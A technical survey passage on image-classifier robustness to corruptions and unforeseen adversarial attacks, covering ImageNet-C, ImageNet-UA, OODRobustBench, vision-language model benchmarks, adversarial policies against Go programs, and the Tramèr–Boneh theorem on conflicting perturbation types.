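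On this account, training with noise teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. It should then do better on noise and on most kinds of blur, which remove fine detail, and worse on fog and low contrast. Adversarial training should have a similar effect. The accuracies on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, in per cent, largely fit:

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
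| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 68 | 57 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Gaussian noise | 92 | 80 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 80 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| AutoAugment | 78 | 76 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

The average in the last column depends on how much weight each corruption gets. A common alternative, the mean corruption error, divides the error on each corruption by an ordinary network's error before averaging. By that measure adversarial training is 8% worse than ordinary training, even though its average accuracy is 4 points higher. Dividing this way gives more weight to corruptions on which the ordinary network makes few errors. For example, the ordinary network gets about 5% of brightened pictures wrong and the adversarially trained one about 13%, which is more than double the error.

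Ordinary networks can use high frequencies to improve their accuracy on clean data. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. The filtered pictures were nearly invisible to people, but the networks still classified about 50% of them correctly.

Two further experiments support the account more directly. In one, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed size within a limited band of frequencies. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones. With high-frequency noise, it made more errors than either. In the other experiment, they put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network and trained it without any noise. Discarding high frequencies was enough to produce the trade-off. Accuracy on shot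 noise rose from 68% to 74%, while accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on fog and from 82% to 69% on contrast.

The account fails at low frequencies, where training on noise should protect against fog just as training on high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy on the thickest fog dropped from 74% to 46%, and accuracy fell even on light fog. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of a photograph's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to fog and contrast as harder to obtain, and notes that random low-frequency changes destroy the natural statistics of the picture. The regular way in which real fog pales a scene may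 also matter, since random noise with the same spectrum does not reproduce it.

The loss of accuracy on fog also varies with the training recipe. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network lost only about 2 points, compared with about 10 for an ImageNet network that Yin and colleagues trained with noise on every picture. The recipes differ in several ways, but Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, which may have limited the loss. AutoAugment did well on both noise and fog, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, but it was still worse than ordinary training at some frequencies.

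Adversarial training looks much worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-152 had 35.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, against 45.0% for an ordinary one. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on contrast. On Gaussian noise, where the frequency account predicts a gain, both networks scored about 35%. Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on clean images, which explains part of the overall loss but not the much larger drops on fog and contrast.

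These results seem to contradict Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, who argued that robustness to attacks and robustness to noise should improve together. Their argument starts from a linear classifier. Suppose it misclassifies a share μ (less than half) of noisy copies of a picture when the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The L2 distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

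> d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. A small error rate under noise thus already implies that a tiny adversarial perturbation exists. Ford and colleagues found that real networks come close to this relation, and that both adversarial training and noise training increased both quantities on CIFAR-10.

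However, the formula applies to Gaussian noise and does not limit how badly the same network may do in fog. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network does fit the prediction in one respect. Its accuracy against an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, was 28.1%, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary network. Noise training gave some protection, but only against extremely small attacks.

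### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and their training data is far larger and more varied than ImageNet. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of them from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. All have downloadable weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the strongest proprietary models. The benchmark has 42 distortions at three strengths each, plus seven on-or-off changes such as flipping the picture, for 133 settings in total.

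The testers did not control which distortions appeared in the training data, so the test may have included noise the models had already seen. For example, compressed photographs are common on the web, which may be why heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one percentage point.

The main comparison used nine of the models and 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test that depends heavily on seeing the picture. On clean pictures, the models scored between 85% and 91%. Most mild distortions lowered scores by a point or less. Upsampling, which enlarges a picture by interpolating between its pixels, hurt every model the most. At the strongest level, it lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, on average about two thirds of the benefit the models got from having a picture at all. Strong elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed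 on rubber, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points.

Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models cut a picture into small patches. Changes in brightness or compression leave the layout inside each patch mostly intact, while stretching and warping disturb it. They did not test this explanation by comparing models with and without patches.

How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much it will lower a model's score. Mild glass blur lowered scores by about 8 points on average, more than most of the strong distortions did. For the Qwen and InternVL models, strong glass blur lowered scores less than mild glass blur. The settings Saxena and colleagues list for glass blur change only the width of the blur, so a wider blur may smooth over the shuffled pixels. For most distortions, though, scores fell further as strength increased. Within a single distortion on MMBench, strength and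 loss had an average rank correlation of 0.71. The mismatch between appearance and loss is mainly between different distortions, whose "mild" and "strong" settings have no common scale.

The good results on noise need the same caution. The strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.10, weaker than the second-weakest of ImageNet-C's five levels. Strong shot noise, which imitates a camera in poor light, still lowered the scores of the InternVL and Gemma models by more than 12 points, but those of the Qwen and Molmo models by only 5 to 6.

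Some of the losses may not come from errors of perception. Turning a picture upside down and inverting its colours each lowered the score by about 10 points. The benchmark keeps the original answer to every question, but these changes can make a different answer correct when the question is about colour or position.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Under strong upsampling, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 26.3 points and the 30-billion-parameter one lost 29.4. Two Qwen models that reason at length before answering lost about 30 points each.

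## Tests on attacks absent from training

A network that works well on images with random snow may still fail when an attacker chooses the brightness of each snowflake. Testers measure this by searching for the worst version of a distortion absent from the network's training. On photographs, adversarial training against one kind of attack usually gives some protection against other kinds, but much less than training on those other attacks would.

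### How a held-out attack works

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that Kaufmann and colleagues built around their formal definition of unforeseen robustness. Each of its attacks is a program A(x, δ) that distorts an image x according to hidden variables δ. In the snow attack, these variables set the brightness of individual snowflakes. In the wood attack, they adjust the waves that form a pattern of rings over the image. In elastic warping, they set how far and in which direction each part of the image moves, and the program smooths these movements so that neighbouring pixels move together.

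The tester limits the size of δ, which gives the attack a perturbation set:

> S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

This limit applies to the hidden variables, not to the pixels. Bending a picture slightly takes only small values of δ, but it can change pixel values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255.

The drawing program has to be differentiable, so that the tester can calculate how a small change in δ would change the picture, and therefore the loss. The tester can then run projected gradient descent on the hidden variables instead of the pixels, for 80 steps in the wood attack and 100 in the snow and warping attacks. This search causes most of the drop in accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of images correctly when the hidden variables were random, but only 1.6% after the search. In a separate comparison, 1,000 random tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient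 search lowered it to 7.2%.

Each attack has low, medium and high strengths, set by changing ε. Kaufmann and colleagues mostly report results at medium strength, where human raters still recognised about nine in ten of the attacked images.

Good results on random distortions do not carry over to optimised ones. DeepAugment with AugMix removed more errors on ImageNet-C than any other training method in Mintun and colleagues' comparison, but it raised accuracy against the optimised attacks only from 1.0% to 1.8%. By contrast, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate than the ordinary network on the random versions of the attacks (43.2% and 40.6%) but more accurate on the optimised versions (13.9% and 10.0%).

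### Training harder against one attack

The first version of ImageNet-UA, from 2019, used different attacks and a different score, so its results are not comparable with the later ones. In the 2019 work, Kang, Sun and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes, training each network against one of eight attacks. Six of the attacks are unforeseen for a network trained on L∞ or L2 perturbations: L1, elastic warping, JPEG (which alters an image in its compressed form), fog, snow and Gabor noise (a stripy texture).

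Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the score compares each network with specialists:

> score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies at those strengths after training on this same attack)

A network that scores 100 against an attack does as well as one trained on that attack. The table gives results for several training budgets. The L∞ budgets are in brightness levels out of 255, and the L2 budgets use the same scale.

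| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L∞ | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

L∞ training with budgets up to 4 improved both the score against L∞ attacks and the mean score on unforeseen attacks. Raising the budget from 4 to 32 increased the L∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the mean score on unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Tests that used only L∞ attacks would have missed this decline.

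Clean accuracy also fell, by 13 points, but this can't fully explain the lower robustness to unforeseen attacks. A network that makes more mistakes on clean images tends to make more on attacked ones, but the network trained with the largest L2 budget had even lower clean accuracy and still averaged 50.5 on unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues concluded that at large budgets the network fits L∞ perturbations at the expense of robustness to other attacks.

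L2 training gave the best results and improved the score on every unforeseen attack except fog. Adding L∞ attacks doubled the computation needed for training but raised the mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Even the best general defence scored far below networks trained on the same attack used to test them, which scored above 80 and often above 90.

Some methods without any adversarial training also helped. In a comparison of networks trained on the full ImageNet, AugMix raised the mean score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0.

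### How strong the test attack should be

The score averages over six strengths because results at a single strength can be misleading. Kang, Sun and colleagues had already tested adversarially trained networks against 32 attacks (five types at six or seven strengths each) in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019). Training against other types of attack protected a network against weak elastic warping, so a tester who tried only weak warping would conclude that robustness transfers well.

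In the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on large L2 perturbations against warping. The network seemed to resist small distortions, but its L2 robustness helped little against larger ones. A weak attack is a poor test because almost any adversarially trained network withstands it, whatever attack it was trained on.

Testing a poorly chosen range of attack strengths can also make a defence look less general than it is. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this by omitting the weak versions of warping and the strong versions of the L∞ and L2 attacks from their results. In the remaining results, training on other attacks appeared to give almost no protection against warping, which the full results contradict. They recommend choosing the range for each attack by its effect on networks trained to resist it. The weakest version should barely reduce such a network's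 accuracy, and the strongest should either reduce it a lot or distort the picture enough to confuse people.

Training on strong warping improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced it against all the other attack types. This conflict held across the full range of strengths, so an unlucky choice of strength cannot explain it.

Ordinary norm attacks have the same problem, since the ranking of defences changes with the size of the perturbation allowed. Scionis and colleagues explain that when accuracy is plotted against perturbation size, the curves of two defences can cross. They propose ranking each defence by the area between its curve and the best accuracy that any defence reaches at each size. According to Bunzel, researchers who publish a new defence usually report only two numbers, its clean accuracy and its accuracy under one standardised attack.

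### Large networks without adversarial training

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA uses all 1,000 classes and eight attacks, and the score is plain mean accuracy. It is harder than the 2019 version because any wrong answer counts as a failure, whereas in 2019 the attack had to push the network towards one particular wrong class.

The table compares several of the networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches. It was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters. Neither had adversarial training. The last column is recalculated from the individual attack scores. All figures are percentages.

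| Network | Clean | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Mean, eight unforeseen attacks | Mean without JPEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| Vision transformer, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
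| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 29.6 |

(Another table in the same paper gives DINOv2 a mean of 27.2%, but its eight individual scores average 27.7%.)

Adversarial training helped the ResNet-50 but recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. With L∞ training, it classified 38.9% of images correctly under an L∞ attack and 10.0% under the unforeseen attacks. ConvNeXt-V2 had no resistance to the L∞ attack, but its accuracy under the unforeseen attacks was almost twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. A standard robustness score is therefore a poor guide to performance under unforeseen attacks when the networks differ in design, size and training data.

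Rankings also depend heavily on which attacks are in the list. L2 training beat L∞ training by almost four points on the mean over eight attacks. The entire advantage came from the JPEG attack, on which the L2-trained network scored 39.7% and the L∞-trained network 6.9%; they were level on the other seven. JPEG also accounts for the lead of the adversarially trained transformer over ConvNeXt-V2. Other evidence also favours L2 training, which Kang and colleagues found better than L∞ training against every type of attack except L∞ itself.

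In this version, mean accuracy on unforeseen attacks rose from 6.4% to 7.9% to 10.0% as the L∞ training budget for the ResNet-50 rose from 2 to 4 to 8 levels. This is consistent with the 2019 results, in which accuracy declined at budgets of 16 and 32, because the later tests stopped at 8.

DINOv2's first place warrants more caution, because its accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.8% when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced the basic L∞ search with a stronger one, and to zero when they added a second strong attack. The same two attacks reduced the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Small losses are normal for adversarially trained networks. Eleven robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lost only 2 to 6 points when AutoAttack replaced projected gradient descent.

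DINOv2 thus appeared to resist L∞ attacks because the search failed to find existing errors. The eight unforeseen attacks use the same basic search, and Kaufmann and colleagues report results from the stronger search only for the L∞ attack. A stronger search might also lower the 27.7%, so the figure is best read as an upper bound. The basic search probably overstates DINOv2's robustness more than that of the adversarially trained networks.

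### Predicting robustness from the standard score

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether robustness to a known attack predicts robustness elsewhere. If it did, designers could keep working on the standard score and expect robustness elsewhere to improve too. They tested 706 robust models, taking 187 from RobustBench and other publications and training the rest themselves.

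Each test changed either the images or the attack, but not both. The tests with shifted images used the attack from training on images from a different source. The 23 shifts were the 15 common corruptions of ImageNet-C and eight collections of new photographs or other pictures. The tests with unseen attacks used the usual images with a new attack. Of the six unseen attacks, one had a larger budget in the same norm, one used a different norm, one changed colours, one warped the image spatially, and two were limited by an estimate of how different the images look to people.

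Robust accuracy fell substantially in both cases. The table gives the average fall in percentage points, together with a predicted ceiling for existing methods.

| Models | Fall, shifted images | Fall, unseen attacks | Ceiling, shifted images (%) | Ceiling, unseen attacks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | 18 | 18 | 66 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | 20 | 42 | 71 | 35 |
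| ImageNet, trained on L∞ | 27 | 22 | 43 | 52 |

The CIFAR-10 model that did best on the standard L∞ test scored 70.7% on that test, 44.4% on shifted images and 35.8% on unseen attacks. An older model scored 43.3%, 25.3% and 24.8% respectively. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, because the better model's score fell by about 30 points on average across the other two tests, and the older model's by only 18. However, both models kept a little under 60% of their standard score, so progress on the standard test did bring smaller gains on the other two.

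For most shifts in the images, the relation between the two scores is close to a straight line:

> robust accuracy on shifted images ≈ slope × standard robust accuracy + intercept

The line usually accounts for more than 90% of the variation between models. For fog on ImageNet, its slope is about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on the standard test adds roughly one point in fog.

Li and colleagues estimated the ceiling by entering a standard score of 100% into the fitted line. By this estimate, an ImageNet model that resisted every attack in the standard test would correctly classify only 43% of attacked images from shifted sources. They conclude that refining existing methods is unlikely to produce high robustness under shift.

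The discount is well supported, but the exact ceilings are much less certain. The best CIFAR-10 model is nearly 30 points short of a perfect standard score, so the prediction extends the line far beyond the data. The fit was weaker under noise, fog and contrast, and on two of the collections of new pictures. For these shifts, it weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the less capable models. The models that depart from the line are therefore mostly the strong ones, which are the best guide to what future models will do.

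How well standard robustness predicts robustness to unseen attacks depends on the type of attack. It predicted robustness to other norms, larger budgets and colour changes fairly well. For CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞ attacks, it had almost no predictive value for warping or for one of the two perceptual attacks. When two scores are unrelated, the fitted line is nearly flat, so the "ceiling" is little more than the average score of today's models. Kaufmann and colleagues found that norm robustness and unforeseen robustness were correlated among adversarially trained networks, but this correlation probably comes from the attacks that behave most like norm attacks.

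Individual methods can fall far from the trend. One 2020 model, trained with hypersphere embedding, ranked 70th on the standard test with 53.8%. It rose to third place overall because it scored 46.2% on unseen attacks, about ten points more than the top model on the standard test. Three adversarial training methods scored 9 to 16 points above the trend on unseen attacks. Another model dropped from 22nd place to 57th, largely because it lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

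Li and colleagues also tested two leading methods from RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions. Both classified at least 80% of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Under the standard L∞ attack, their accuracy fell to 1% or less, even on unshifted images.

### Opponents that adapt to the defence in Go

Image classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker, so greater general ability might also make them more robust. The board game Go is a favourable setting for testing this idea because the best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program should not have to give up ordinary skill to become robust.

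*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described neural networks that beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting blind spots, without playing good Go. The most reliable blind spot involves large ring-shaped groups of stones. One of these networks won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, but amateurs easily beat the network. People can also learn to defend against the ring attack without much trouble.

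*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new opponents against each defended program. The opponents could query the program's network but not see its weights.

The first defence, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small fraction of the program's practice games, at most a few tenths of a per cent, from hand-written positions based on the known attack. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the program trained against the latest opponent until it stopped improving, and then a new opponent trained against the improved program. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from the way convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small regions. This program trained only by playing against itself.

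The table gives the win rates of the new opponents. Programs play better when they examine more positions before each move. KataGo is superhuman at 64 positions, while the transformer needed 32,768 to reach the level of top human players.

| Defence | What the program trained against | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Known ring attack | 512 | 91% |
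| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Known ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring attack and the two opponents above | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Nine successive opponents | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Nine successive opponents | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | No attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The two trained defences worked against the attacks they had seen. The program with hand-written positions never lost to the original opponent, and after nine rounds the other program lost only a few per cent of its games to any earlier opponent. Neither defence worked against an opponent trained afterwards. The new opponent that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it played, and the one that won 42% used 26%.

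Most of the new opponents still relied on ring-shaped groups but varied the size and position of the ring, or the stones inside it. A person would hardly notice the difference and would defend in the same way, but the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the attack. This failure is narrower than in the image tests, because the defences failed against variations of an attack used in training. One opponent found a different kind of weakness, and it accounts for the 91% in the first row.

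The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Even the original opponent, which was not trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both players misjudge. They did not test this, and they say a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

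The defences made attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 positions won only 4% when the program examined 4,096. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent that won 65% against the December 2023 program won 27% when that program examined 65,536 positions. However, more search does not reliably stop attacks, because other opponents in the table still won about half their games or more at 65,536 positions.

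Tseng and colleagues found that learning to defend against any fixed opponent takes much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round contest, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough attacks, but finding that many would require methods that use much less computation.

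A defence tested only against a fixed opponent can look stronger than it is. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional layers with transformer layers and greatly reduced the success rate of the original ring attack, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues' two trained defences also did well against that attack, but both lost to opponents trained against them.

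## Why robustness to named perturbations does not add up to general robustness

A designer is unlikely to reach general robustness by defending against a longer and longer list of perturbations, such as L∞ noise, L1 noise, rotation and fog. A defence guarantees nothing outside its own perturbation set, and the sets that matter in practice rarely contain one another. Robustness to one perturbation can also reduce robustness to another. Even a defence against every perturbation on the list can fail when an attacker combines two of them, and enlarging a set to cover more eventually brings in images whose correct label has changed. Some of these claims are much better supported than others.

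### When robustness is certain to transfer

A classifier that is right on every member of a perturbation set is also right on every member of any subset. For norm balls, containment is easy to check. An L∞ ball of radius ε lets each of *n* input values change by at most ε, so the L2 norm of the change can reach ε·√*n* and the L1 norm can reach ε·*n*. An L2 or L1 ball needs at least that radius to contain the L∞ ball.

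A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 4/255 can have an L2 length of about 6.1 and an L1 length of about 2,361. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tested ImageNet networks with smaller budgets of 2 for L2 and 255 for L1, so neither of those balls contains the L∞ ball. The L∞ ball doesn't contain them either, because both let an attacker turn a black value fully white. On CIFAR-10, the L1 ball would need a radius of 96.38 to contain the standard L∞ ball, but the usual radius is 12.

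In practice, very little robustness transfers from L∞ to L1 attacks. Croce and Hein tested five L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, which had robust accuracies of 51% to 66% under L∞ attacks but only 5% to 11% under L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) also found that L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. The ten RobustBench leaderboard models it tested lost an average of 23.5 percentage points of robust accuracy when each was tested under its worst norm instead of L∞.

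Robustness to two sets of perturbations can also guarantee robustness to some perturbations outside both. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if two perturbed images lie on the same side, every image on the straight line between them does too. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) uses this to show that a linear classifier robust to an L1 ball and an L∞ ball is also robust to their convex hull, which includes all the points between them. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union of the two balls has a radius of about 0.22. The largest that fits inside the hull has a radius of about 0.62, which is more than the standard L2 budget of 0.5.

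Networks are only roughly linear around an image, but the prediction held up well. Croce and Hein took an ImageNet network trained on L∞ attacks and gave it one more pass through the data, using only L1 and L∞ attacks. Its accuracy under L2 attacks rose from 17.7% to 41.1%, about the same as the accuracy of a network trained on L2 attacks.

A designer can make a model robust to perturbations in the norms between two extremes without training on those norms. This doesn't help with rotations or shifts, which lie outside small balls in every norm. The search for the worst case also has to change, because Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that gradient-based methods cannot reliably find the most damaging rotation or shift.

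### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

When neither set of perturbations contains the other, robustness to one may conflict with robustness to the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple task with two equally common labels, + and −, where each input contains one strong feature and many weak ones.

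In a version with 10,000 weak features, the strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the label is + and −0.03 when it is −. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. But for inputs labelled +, the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

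An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature of an input labelled + by that amount. The mean of each feature falls from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean of their sum falls from 300 to −300, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The same attacker can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged.

An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2, which barely matters when its mean is 300. But the same attacker can use the whole budget on the strong feature and change it from 1 to −1.

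| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack, budget 0.06 | L1 attack, budget 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |

A more sophisticated classifier might seem able to combine the two. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem rules this out. If η is the size of the weak features' mean (0.03 here), every classifier satisfies

> error under L∞ attacks with budget 2η + error under L1 attacks with budget 2 ≥ 1

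A classifier that ignores the input and always answers + gets half the inputs wrong under each attack, so its two error rates add up to 1. No classifier can have a lower average error rate across the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation *mutually exclusive* when this is the case.

The proof considers inputs whose strong feature points to + and whose weak features point to −. An L∞ attacker can produce them from examples labelled + by reversing the weak features, and an L1 attacker can produce them from examples labelled − by reversing the strong feature. The two sets of inputs have the same probability distribution but opposite correct labels, so any answer that is right for one attack is wrong for the other.

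Let *p* be the probability that the classifier answers + on these inputs, and *q* the probability that it answers + on the reverse kind, with the strong feature pointing to − and the weak ones to +. Then

> accuracy under the L∞ attack = ½(*p* + 1 − *q*)
>
> accuracy under the L1 attack = ½(*q* + 1 − *p*)

These accuracies add up to 1 for any *p* and *q*. The calculation uses one particular attack of each type, and the worst attack within the budget can only lower the accuracies.

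More training data cannot help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. A designer also cannot build one classifier for each attack and switch between them, because the input does not show which attack produced it.

The two kinds of robustness conflict completely only when the L∞ attacker can fully reverse the weak features. If the attacker can change each value by only 0.02, the sum of the weak features still has a mean of 100, and its sign is correct 84% of the time. The L1 attack hardly affects this sum, so one classifier resists both attacks fairly well.

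Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L∞ noise and small shifts of the image. The features lie on a grid, and a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that looks for the strong feature in its usual place fails when a shift moves it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and sums the remaining features withstands the shift but not an L∞ attack. For one choice of settings, each attack has a classifier that keeps its error rate below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

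### The cost of joint training on real images

Tramèr and Boneh looked for the same conflict in real images by training networks against several attacks at once. For each training image, they ran every attack and trained on the altered image with the highest loss. They compared these networks with others that were each trained against only one attack.

A jointly trained network faces an attacker who can choose the most damaging attack for each image. If the attacks did not conflict, the network's accuracy could at best equal that of the least accurate specialist. The table gives both accuracies in per cent.

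| Images | Attacks | Least accurate specialist, on its own attack | Jointly trained network, worst attack for each image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 66.2 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotation with shifts | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation with shifts | 91.4 | 83.8 |
| MNIST | L∞, L1 and L2 | 71.8 | 52.4 |

Joint training usually lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Part of this gap could arise without any conflict between the types of robustness, because the comparison assumes that every specialist fails on the same images. Average accuracy over the attacks does not depend on that assumption, and it was also lower. For L∞ and L1 on CIFAR-10, it was 68.6% for the specialists and 64.1% for the joint network.

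The networks trained jointly on CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they lost accuracy only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not learn features that withstand both attacks. However, a shortage of data would produce much the same result. More images could reduce that shortage, but they would not remove the conflict described by the theorem.

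The poor result on MNIST with three norms has another cause. MNIST images are mostly black, and a network trained on L∞ attacks learns to ignore any pixel value below about 0.3, which is the L∞ budget. L1 and L2 attacks can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so a gradient-based search has no information about which pixels to change. This effect, called gradient masking, makes a network look more robust than it is. The L∞-trained network classified 78.1% of images correctly under a gradient-based L2 attack but only 14.0% under an attack that does not use gradients.

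Joint training also caused gradient masking. The training attacks relied on gradients, so the network could lower its loss by making its gradients less useful to those attacks instead of becoming robust to L1 and L2 changes. Some of the missing accuracy on MNIST is therefore due to weak attacks during training and does not show that the three kinds of robustness conflict.

Croce and Hein later found that a network trained against one kind of attack can quickly gain robustness to a second, but lose some robustness to the first. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks and trained it for three more passes through the data on a mixture of L1 and L∞ attacks. Its accuracy under L1 attacks rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, while its accuracy under L∞ attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

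The conflict can also be mostly one-way. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and measured how training on some of 21 attacks affected robustness to others. Training on norm attacks improved robustness to most of the semantic attacks, which include natural corruptions, but training on most of the semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm attacks. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Starting from this network may exaggerate the imbalance, because a network already trained for L∞ robustness has more of that robustness to lose.

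### Whether the theorem applies to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their task is much simpler than real data, and that such tasks do not necessarily show adversarial examples to be inevitable in practice. They suspect that networks are vulnerable because the networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the simple task.

The strict theorem probably does not hold for photographs. Its proof requires attacks that make inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images in four datasets and found that images with different labels are much further apart than the usual attack budgets. It also proves that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier can be both accurate and robust.

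A rough calculation extends the point to two norms. Suppose one attacker changes a CIFAR-10 image within an L∞ budget of 8/255, and another changes a second image within an L1 budget of 12. The two altered images can be identical only if the originals differ by no more than about 9 brightness levels per colour value on average. Photographs of a cat and a lorry normally differ by far more.

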